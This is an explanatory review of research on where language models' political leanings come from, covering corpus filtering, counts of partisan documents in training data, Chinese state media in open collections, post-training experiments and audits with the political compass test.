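Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop filtering by word list. Many developers now block whole sites by address.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that the OSCAR team identified adult pages in its multilingual collection with a list that schools normally use to control what pupils can open. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the developers applied a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address before looking at any page's text.

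Blocking sites by address avoids deleting a court judgment over one word, but it can remove everything people wrote on a site. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus whose developers blocked a site if even a small share of its pages contained forbidden expressions. They preferred to block too much rather than too little, and acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites. They also blocked 5ch.net, a large anonymous forum where Japanese people discuss politics and many other subjects.

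Quality scores, like the one the Olmo 3 team gave each page, are another kind of filter. They could change the politics of a collection even if they use no political words, because pages score well when they resemble examples the developers chose. Counting the opinions in the remaining pages would show whether this happens.

### Counting left and right

Ceron and colleagues made such a count for three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The families' training data hardly overlap, so a lean common to all three couldn't come from one shared collection. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from most collections and 500,000 from the largest, Dolma3. They left out material devoted to code and mathematics, then removed non-English documents.

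Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document took that side's label. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma decided. The models were instructed to consider a document's wording, positions and omissions. The instructions defined left and right by the Democratic and Republican parties, and listed "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning. But "estate tax" is the tax's ordinary legal name in the United States, so a lawyer's guide to inheritance could look slightly left-wing by this standard.

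| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
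| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, but both are rare. They make up 5.4 percent of the pretraining collections on average and about 2.5 percent of the post-training ones. The rest includes casual conversation, arithmetic, Python exercises and cancer research. A critical theorist would object to calling all of this neutral, because a page on how to choose a mortgage assumes a private housing market. There are probably far more such pages than articles for or against rent caps. The count therefore covers ideology in the everyday sense but very little of it in the critical sense.

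The high ratio of 6.28 for the example answers rests on only 523 right-leaning documents. The subjects of the political documents may also partly explain it. Common keywords in this collection include "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so some of the left-leaning documents are probably examples of an assistant declining to repeat a stereotype. The labelling instructions treated social justice as a progressive cause, but left and right disagree about whether such a refusal is left-wing politics or ordinary manners.

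The table also gives a rough indication of what selecting for quality does. Dolmino3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma3, yet its ratio of left to right is only slightly lower. The share of news fell much more, from 1.09 to 0.10 percent of the collection for left-leaning outlets and from 0.20 to 0.02 percent for right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation mostly preserves the direction of a collection's political leaning but changes its strength on some issues. That is plausible, but Dolma3 and Dolmino3 differ in more than one filter. Comparing the same pages before and after a single rule is applied, as in the study of C4, would be a better test.

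### What the classifier misses

The classifier found right-leaning documents more reliably than left-leaning ones. Its recall, the share of documents of a given kind that it found, was 59 percent for left-leaning and 75 percent for right-leaning articles in a set of 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It often mistook the left-leaning articles it missed for neutral ones. The published ratios may therefore be too low. Dividing each count for Dolma3 by the matching recall gives a corrected ratio:

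(18,196 ÷ 0.59) ÷ (10,260 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 30,800 ÷ 13,700 ≈ 2.25

In a second test, on 145 documents from the training data, recall was 81 percent for the left and 89 percent for the right, which would give a ratio of about 1.95. This test is probably the better guide, since most training documents aren't news articles.

Neither correction accounts for false alarms, neutral documents labelled as political, which matter greatly when nearly all documents are neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 percent of Dolma3's neutral documents as left-leaning, that would account for about 4,500 of the 18,196, or almost a quarter. The second test couldn't detect this error because it included no neutral documents. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, or it would have found far more political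 documents. Nobody has measured that rate, however. False alarms split evenly between left and right would make the imbalance look smaller than it is, while false alarms mostly on the left would make it look larger.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by looking at where documents came from. They took 94 of the most visited American news outlets and classed each as left or right according to how people had labelled its articles. Between 80 and 86 percent of the political documents from these outlets came from left-leaning ones, which supports the finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) were left-leaning, so the collections may simply reflect the balance of popular American news sites. The check also isn't fully independent of the original count, because it used only documents that the classifier had already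 labelled left or right.

### Eight policy issues and a correlation of 0.88

The researchers needed a common scale to compare the data with the models. They took 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week, from European voting advice applications, which help voters find the party closest to their views. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with twelve different instructions, and collected thirty answers for each combination, or 2,160 per statement. From these answers they calculated a stance between −1 (consistently against) and +1 (consistently in favour) on each of eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment.

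For the training documents, another language model judged whether each one supported or opposed the policy, and the stance was:

stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, so the stance was 348 ÷ 968, or about +0.36. The researchers then calculated the correlation between data and model across the eight issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlations for seven pairings of a model with a collection averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia, which often failed to give a usable answer, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example answers. Five of the seven pairings used versions of Olmo 3, so the average represents fewer than seven separate cases.

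Eight points would be few under any circumstances, and for Falcon the margin of error runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The way the issues are worded causes a bigger problem. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of them, such as a larger welfare state, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restricting migration. Suppose that a collection and a model both lean left on everything, but that the collection's lean on an issue says nothing about how strongly the model leans on it. With invented numbers, their stances might be:

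| | Four issues where support is left-wing | Four issues where support is right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | +0.2, +0.4, +0.2, +0.4 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.2, −0.4 |
| Model | +0.2, +0.2, +0.4, +0.4 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.4, −0.4 |

Within either group of four issues, the correlation is zero. Across all eight it is 0.90, only because the data and the model are both positive on the first four and negative on the rest. A correlation such as 0.88 can therefore mean little more than that both lean left.

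The collections are also too similar for researchers to tell which one shaped a model. Over the eight issues, RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Since Falcon's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, their correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon never trained on the Pile. With post-training data, models may even influence the collection, because developers often use existing models to write example answers, which can carry those models' stances into the new data.

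Ceron and colleagues say their correlation doesn't establish a cause. But Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished versions, so post-training can't be the only source of its stances. Law and order also had the weakest stance in most of the data and in most of the models, which hints at a connection on that issue. The researchers cite similar work on 32 United States Supreme Court cases, which also found a strong correlation between models' opinions and their training text. To get closer to a cause, researchers would have to find text that differs clearly from other text on the same subject and add it to a model's training.

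### Chinese state media in an open collection

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, combines six studies to trace models' answers back to Chinese state media. The researchers began with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contains 530,694 articles from both party and commercial newspapers that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

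In the first study, the team looked for this material in CulturaX, an open collection that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. They listed every run of five words in each document, scored how much two documents' lists overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 different runs each would reach that score if they shared 100. Research assistants who read pairs just above the threshold thought at least 85 percent contained text copied from each other or from a common source.

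The team matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The same method matched only 0.13 percent to Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the term, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. A model trained on this collection therefore learns a good part of what it knows about the Communist Party in the Party's own phrases.

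Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Blocking official addresses would therefore miss most of the material. The filters described above wouldn't catch it either, since an official report on a Party congress has complete sentences and no rude words. State media also spread more easily because they are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

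Weatherby guessed, without searching the training text, that a model's mistake about a book came from phrases that two groups of writers had put together. Waight and colleagues searched the text, so their result is stronger, but it doesn't show that every matching page is propaganda. Most matches share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and some officials and companies presumably use the standard phrases without being told to.

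### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The team picked 1,000 such phrases, each twenty words long, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn it into the real ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases, and they completed the ordinary ones no more often.

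Official language is famously repetitive, so perhaps anyone could guess how these phrases end. The team tested this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain an ending is:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

p is the share of times a particular ending follows the opening words, and the sum runs over all the endings. H is 0 if only one ending occurs and about 0.69 if two endings are equally common. The median was 0.836 for the state-coordinated phrases and close to 0 for the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess. Some models could also continue longer passages. Claude Opus, for example, continued a report by the state news agency Xinhua on Xi's New Year address for 2018.

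This is good evidence that the training data contained such phrases, although they might have come from foreign newspapers that quoted Chinese officials. It doesn't show that the phrases affected the opinions the models express.

### "Is China an autocracy?"

For the third study, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. One version trained on scripted news, and another on articles from state-controlled newspapers that the government hadn't scripted, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length. A third trained on Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated material. The team then used the same examples, mostly in English, to teach every version to answer questions. They asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to China than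 the original model's.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version won almost 80 percent of these comparisons, compared with about half if the extra training had made no difference. The other two versions also became more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy whose socialist system fully reflected "people's democracy".

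The answer to a single question can mislead, so the average over 144 questions is more reliable. When the team asked whether local elections in China were fair, the version trained on web pages answered yes and wrongly added that China had a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news mentioned that candidates needed the government's approval.

Because the original model and the questions stayed the same, this study supports a causal claim about Llama 2. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the effect doesn't come merely from training on Chinese newspapers. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese and to Chinese in traditional characters, which share many written characters with the training text. It was weaker in English. The team obtained similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

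The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The team trained the models on the scripted articles last, and later material tends to influence a model more. To save computing power, they also adjusted a small set of added weights instead of retraining the whole model. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training example answers into Chinese, so a company that post-trains its models extensively in Chinese might remove some of it. *It's the humans, not the data* even attributes such country preferences mainly to post-training.

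### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed state-coordinated media, they should answer more favourably about China in Chinese, the language of most of that material. The fourth study put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The team translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

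The team then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and in 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger models showed a larger gap. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese. This could reflect the influence of Chinese state media, or a more general difference in opinion between people writing in Chinese and people writing in English.

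Comparing a model's answers in two languages can't reveal a slant that appears in both. The team found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. China regulates its own developers directly, so the web text they use is probably not the only cause of this result.

Researchers tend to ask blunter questions than other people do, so the fifth study used 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of a chatbot, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In about half of the WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, people asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. Only 30 percent asked for information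 or an opinion. Someone can therefore receive the official phrases in a school essay without having asked the model to assess the Party.

### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study asked whether the pattern held outside China. The team chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. A government that controls the press in such a country can influence much of what is written in its language. The team asked models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking.

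In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the country than their answers in English. Where the press was freest, the two were about equal, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern didn't appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models weren't simply more positive overall in languages such as Turkmen.

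Press freedom is correlated with wealth, education, how much people write online and many other things, and a comparison of 37 countries can't separate all of them. People in some less free countries may also sincerely admire their governments, or may write less criticism because it is dangerous. The danger would still be an effect of state control, but it would work through missing criticism rather than scripted articles. The mechanism may not be limited to propaganda, since a smaller study of vaccination schedules suggests that official information in a country's own language also influenced the models' answers, an effect most people would welcome.

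### Newer models and rival explanations

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer models for a companion website, and the main results held. Every newer model still gave answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. The newer models also completed many more of the state-coordinated phrases, but this may be due more to their size than to Chinese propaganda, since larger models memorise more of their training data in general.

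Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, without direction from the state. The Llama experiment is some evidence for this, because even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable. However, censorship could have removed criticism from those pages too. Developers may have trained their models differently in different languages. Matching phrases may come from official language that has spread well beyond the government. The team argues that state control explains all six results together better than any of these alternatives.

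That argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect. The studies of CulturaX and memorised phrases show that the material was available to models, the Llama experiment shows that it can change answers, and the comparisons between languages show the expected pattern in commercial systems. The size of the effect in those systems is still unknown, because measuring it would require training a commercial model on the Chinese web as it would have been without state control, and nobody has that text.

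## Experiments that compare models before and after a change in training

Waight and colleagues could say that scripted news changed Llama 2's answers because they also had a version of the model that had not been trained on it. Other researchers have used similar comparisons to study other stages of training. The smaller the difference in training between the versions, the more precisely researchers can identify the cause. Adding one set of articles is a small change, but comparing a company's base model with its chat model shows only the combined effect of everything the company did in post-training.

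### Adding partisan text to a trained model

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an important source of the view that slant comes from the training text. Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They then gave each version the 62 statements of the political compass test, which has social and economic scales from −10 to +10.

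The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the added text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa went from +2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower scores are more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and news text moved it by 0.64. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push the model to the extremes. The experiment therefore also shows that a model is hard to move once it has learned from a large collection of text.

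The added text also affected tasks other than expressing opinions. When Feng and colleagues trained the versions to detect hate speech, those given left-leaning text were generally better at recognising it against black or LGBTQ people, while those given right-leaning text were generally better at recognising it against men or white people. The differences were mostly a point or two of accuracy.

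### Seven models before and after post-training

Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University challenged this view in *It's the humans, not the data*. They compared the base and chat models of seven companies, four Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote descriptions of 79 incidents between two unnamed countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers filled in the names using all 28 pairs of eight countries, then asked each model in English, French and Chinese whether country A or country B had acted more justifiably.

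A model might pick China for reasons unrelated to China, such as a tendency to answer "A" or to favor whichever side is defending. To control for this, Bladon and Bent wrote versions with the roles reversed, swapped the order of the countries, and also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. They converted the probabilities the model gave to the two letters into log-odds. If the log-odds for China are +2.0 when China is option A and +1.0 when it is option B, the preference for China is the average, +1.5, and the tendency to pick A accounts for the 0.5 difference in each direction. For their main results, they kept only the 31 incidents in which the two opposite questions usually got opposite answers.

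These are the results for the Chinese companies' models, asked in English:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the log-odds gives the odds. For Qwen:

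base model: e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86

chat model: e^2.91 ≈ 18.4

The probability of siding with China was 46 percent for the base model and 95 percent for the chat model. The odds rose about 21-fold, from slightly below even to about 18 to 1.

The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their maker's side, if that means towards China for a Chinese company and away from it for a Western one. This could easily be luck. If each model's direction were a coin flip, at least six would match their maker's side in 8 of 128 cases, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.125. A t-test, which also takes the size of each change into account, gives a p-value of 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But that result depends on the two models with the most doubtful measurements, GLM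 and Mistral. Dropping both raises the p-value to about 0.17.

GLM's base model was unusual in already favouring some countries strongly over others, and post-training evened this out. Bladon and Bent suspect that it had been trained on instructions and answers before its release, as Olmo 3's base model was. The results for Mistral, the French model, are less informative. Its base version gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.0004 in English, and its chat version gave them only 0.09, so the measured preferences rest on a small share of the models' likely responses. "The maker's side" is also a loose description of Mistral's politics, since the chat version favoured France in French (+0.45) but disfavoured it in English (−1.46).

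Qwen's result is much firmer. Its base model put almost all its probability on the two answer letters, so the result doesn't reflect a failure to answer. The chat model still favoured China when instructed to be as neutral as possible, though the log-odds on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. Among invented countries, it favoured Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and English-sounding Bretherland least, so memorised facts about China can't fully explain the preference.

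However, most users would see less of this preference than the odds of 18 to 1 suggest. When the researchers let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the log-odds fell to +0.84, and its final choices favoured China about as often as its opponents. Qwen tended to choose option B whichever country that was, so the preference that remained in the probabilities didn't show in its answers.

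All the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. More seriously, Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a leaning that their question doesn't bring out. Post-training would then reveal the leaning instead of creating it.

### Which part of post-training matters

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined the stages of post-training separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and tested them repeatedly during training. Their 550 questions covered 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

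The example answers had a large effect, often within the first tenth of the training. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. The collections differ in the same way, with 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones supportive. Neither collection was designed to teach views on immigration. Artificial answers tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, so the Alpaca result may not reflect a left-wing lean.

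The pairs of better and worse answers changed much less. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works by raising a margin for each pair:

margin = (log-odds of the better answer over the worse one now) − (the same log-odds before this stage)

If the preferred answer in a training pair supports rent caps and the rejected one opposes them, widening the margin between them makes the model more favourable to caps. If both answers support caps and the preferred one is only better organised, the model mostly learns to organise its answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in two popular collections differed in style, tone or length and hardly at all in stance. When they trained models on new pairs with opposite stances, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, an older method, barely changed that model's support because it penalises a model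 for departing from its starting point.

The researchers conclude that the example answers set a model's values and that ordinary preference data rarely changes them. In their own results, however, one of the popular preference datasets raised support on climate change by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with a third method. Both shifts are larger than the 15-point shift on immigration that they count as an effect of Alpaca.

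Other work suggests that the content of the training data matters more than which stage uses it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a non-political preference for harmless options through the published stages of two Olmo models. In the chat model, the preference rose sharply during DPO, which used pairs ranking an assistant's replies. It never appeared in the reasoning model, whose DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small Olmo 2 model's preference for stereotyped sentences hardly changed. It was 59.1 percent after training on example answers, 59.9 percent after DPO and 59.4 percent after a further 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

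In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They used eleven mixtures, from entirely one party's answers to entirely the other's. On the questions used in training, the models leaned further than their data. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model typically sided with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions left out of training. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but not the lean itself.

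A second round of training on balanced example answers brought the models back to the political middle, but using DPO with balanced preference pairs left their lean almost unchanged. To neutralise a strongly Democratic model, a clear majority of the pairs had to favour Republican answers. A developer who discovers a slant late in training may therefore need data slanted the other way to remove it.

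### Slant from data that isn't political

Liu and colleagues also had their partisan models answer thousands of questions from ordinary tests, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The tests contained no opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up some of the partisan models' lean with every test, smaller model and method the researchers tried. Ceron and colleagues' count of political documents would classify a set of mathematics answers as neutral, so such a count can miss a source of slant when other models have written part of the training data.

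In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of model and four datasets of facts about science, everyday life and other subjects, from which they had removed the few political examples. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in eleven of the twelve combinations of model size and dataset. The left lean was clearest on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

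On climate change, the left-leaning statement may often be closer to the science. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The researchers also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones simply shared similar wording, by training a very simple model that used only runs of up to three words. Style could explain the lean for only one of the four collections.

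This experiment has no real "before" measurement, because a base model doesn't score statements. Truth training may have created the left lean or brought out one that was already there, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. All twelve reward models started from Pythia, whose pretraining text already leaned left.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Post-training may be able to remove a slant as well as add one. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to remove one from Qwen3-14B. They looked for slant by making the same request about two subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered criticisms of particular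 laws and movements, though either reply might look reasonable on its own.

Their first measure, sentiment consistency, has another language model compare the framing of the two replies. Their second, helpfulness consistency, scores how fully each reply does what the user asked. They needed both because a model can look balanced by being evasive with everyone. They built the same idea into the training. On the prompts about framing, they calculated the reward roughly as:

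reward = balance × helpfulness

A refusal, even a perfectly balanced one, has a helpfulness of zero and so earns no reward. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the released models the researchers tested, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Training also raised Qwen's score on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses quite different prompts, from 82 to 98 percent. Written instructions were less effective than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' framing became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

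This is a large improvement for so little training, but "helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name for a score that averages the helpfulness of all the replies. A model that refused everybody equally would be perfectly consistent and score zero. "Balance" here means the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for each topic. If Gemini wrote a milder reply for one side, the trained model would learn a midpoint skewed toward the other side.

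Phan and colleagues show that post-training can reduce a slant wherever it came from, but their results don't show that post-training caused it.

### Do base models already lean?

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as its later versions, whereas Bladon and Bent found most base models close to neutral. But Ceron and colleagues asked about policies such as free childcare, while Bladon and Bent asked about clashes between countries. A model could learn from the web that free childcare is popular without learning anything consistent about which side is in the right when countries clash.

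The subject can't explain everything, because *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on American survey questions. Three base models landed near the political centre, and their chat versions landed near strong Democrats. The one exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which landed between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 survey.

Base models are also bad at answering questions, which can make a lean look smaller than it is. Suppose a base model has learned to support a policy in 80 percent of its answers, but it loses track of the question half the time and then answers at random:

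0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

After post-training, the model follows every question and supports the policy 80 percent of the time. That is 30 points from an even split, up from 15, although what the model learned about the policy hasn't changed. This pattern would fit Olmo 3, whose base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions but less strongly. It doesn't fit Qwen so well, because Qwen's base model leaned slightly *against* China, if at all.

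Researchers can get a base model to answer yes-or-no questions by putting a few answered questions in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that Llama and Olmo base models gave no yes-or-no answers without such examples. With the examples in the prompt, post-training had a small or moderate effect on the answers to most questions, but it reversed the lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

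An average score near the middle can also hide strong opinions, because a base model that writes like a Republican half the time and like a Democrat the other half would get the same average as a model that never took a side. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B completed sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of abortion.

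Tam also found a pattern of numbers inside the chat model that distinguishes Democratic from Republican tweets. Across 84 prompts, scores on this pattern varied less than a third as much in the chat model as in the base model. Tam concludes that post-training hides a model's partisan knowledge without erasing it. This is plausible, but Tam derived the pattern from the chat model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not mean the same thing.

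Tam suspects that the left-wing lean in other studies comes partly from making models choose between "agree" and "disagree". According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models sided with the Swiss left on general principles but moved towards the centre-right on specific bills put to referendums. Some of them simply rejected more proposals once the costs were clear. A comparison between base and chat models could therefore give different results depending on which of these questions the researchers asked.

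Bladon and Bent's own figures on language provide some evidence that pretraining plays a role. All seven *base* models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 in log-odds. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about once in 64 tries. The shifts are mostly small, but post-training can't have caused them, except perhaps in GLM. They are also consistent with what Waight and colleagues found in commercial models.

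The claim that a model's political lean comes from something other than "the data" is therefore too strong. The Llama 2 experiment shows that the effect of changing the pretraining text can survive post-training, since every version received the same example answers afterwards. Liu and colleagues show that post-training can give a model a political lean by itself, and Alibaba's post-training probably did so with Qwen. Nobody yet knows how much each stage contributes to the political lean of the models most people use.

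### An experiment that could decide between them

To find out, researchers would have to vary both stages in the same experiment. They could pretrain one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with more writing by tenants. They would then post-train a copy of each on neutral example answers and another copy on answers that favour rent caps. With invented numbers, the log-odds of supporting a cap might be:

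| Pretraining text | Neutral example answers | Example answers favouring caps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| More writing by tenants | +0.6 | +2.4 |

The tenants' writing adds 0.4 with neutral example answers but 1.2 with the other example answers. If the two changes simply added up, the model with both would reach +1.6 (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0). It reaches +2.4, so 0.8 comes from the combination. A result like this would not let us divide the slant into a share from pretraining and a share from post-training, because each stage made the other more effective. Identical rows would have meant that the pretraining text didn't matter, and identical columns would have meant the same for the example answers.

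The researchers should write the example answers themselves, since Liu and colleagues' result means a model could pass on its own political lean even through arithmetic. They should ask the models about both party politics and conflicts between countries, in more than one language. Prompts for the base models should include sample questions and answers on unrelated subjects, so that these models don't seem neutral merely because they can't follow the format.

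Pretraining even two large models this way would be very expensive. A cheaper start would be to test every published stage of Olmo 3 on Bladon and Bent's incidents and Ceron and colleagues' policy statements. Bladon and Bent recommend using such staged models. Their explanation would hold for Olmo if the preference between countries appeared only after training on example answers, and would fail if the base model, given help with the format, already had the preference.

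## Audits of released models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate stages of Olmo 3, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok keep theirs private, so outsiders have to audit the released products to learn how they lean politically. Audits are cheap, so there are many, and their results often seem contradictory. In autumn 2026, one team found that OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts about Swedish politics, while another found that it chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers about American elections. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the auditors asked the models to do.

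### How the political compass test works

Many auditors have used the political compass test, which Feng and colleagues also used to score their retrained models. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The test scores answers on an economic scale from left (−10) to right (+10) and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

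The test's owners keep the scoring formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the test's website and found that they could reproduce the scores almost exactly by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each answer. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither.

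Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, and the social score by 0.47. Someone who gave the most left-wing or most right-wing answer every time would therefore end up at the edge of the scale:

economic: 18 × 1.11 ÷ 2 ≈ 10

social: 43 × 0.47 ÷ 2 ≈ 10

Reversing one answer about the economy can shift a model by more than a tenth of the distance from the centre to the edge.

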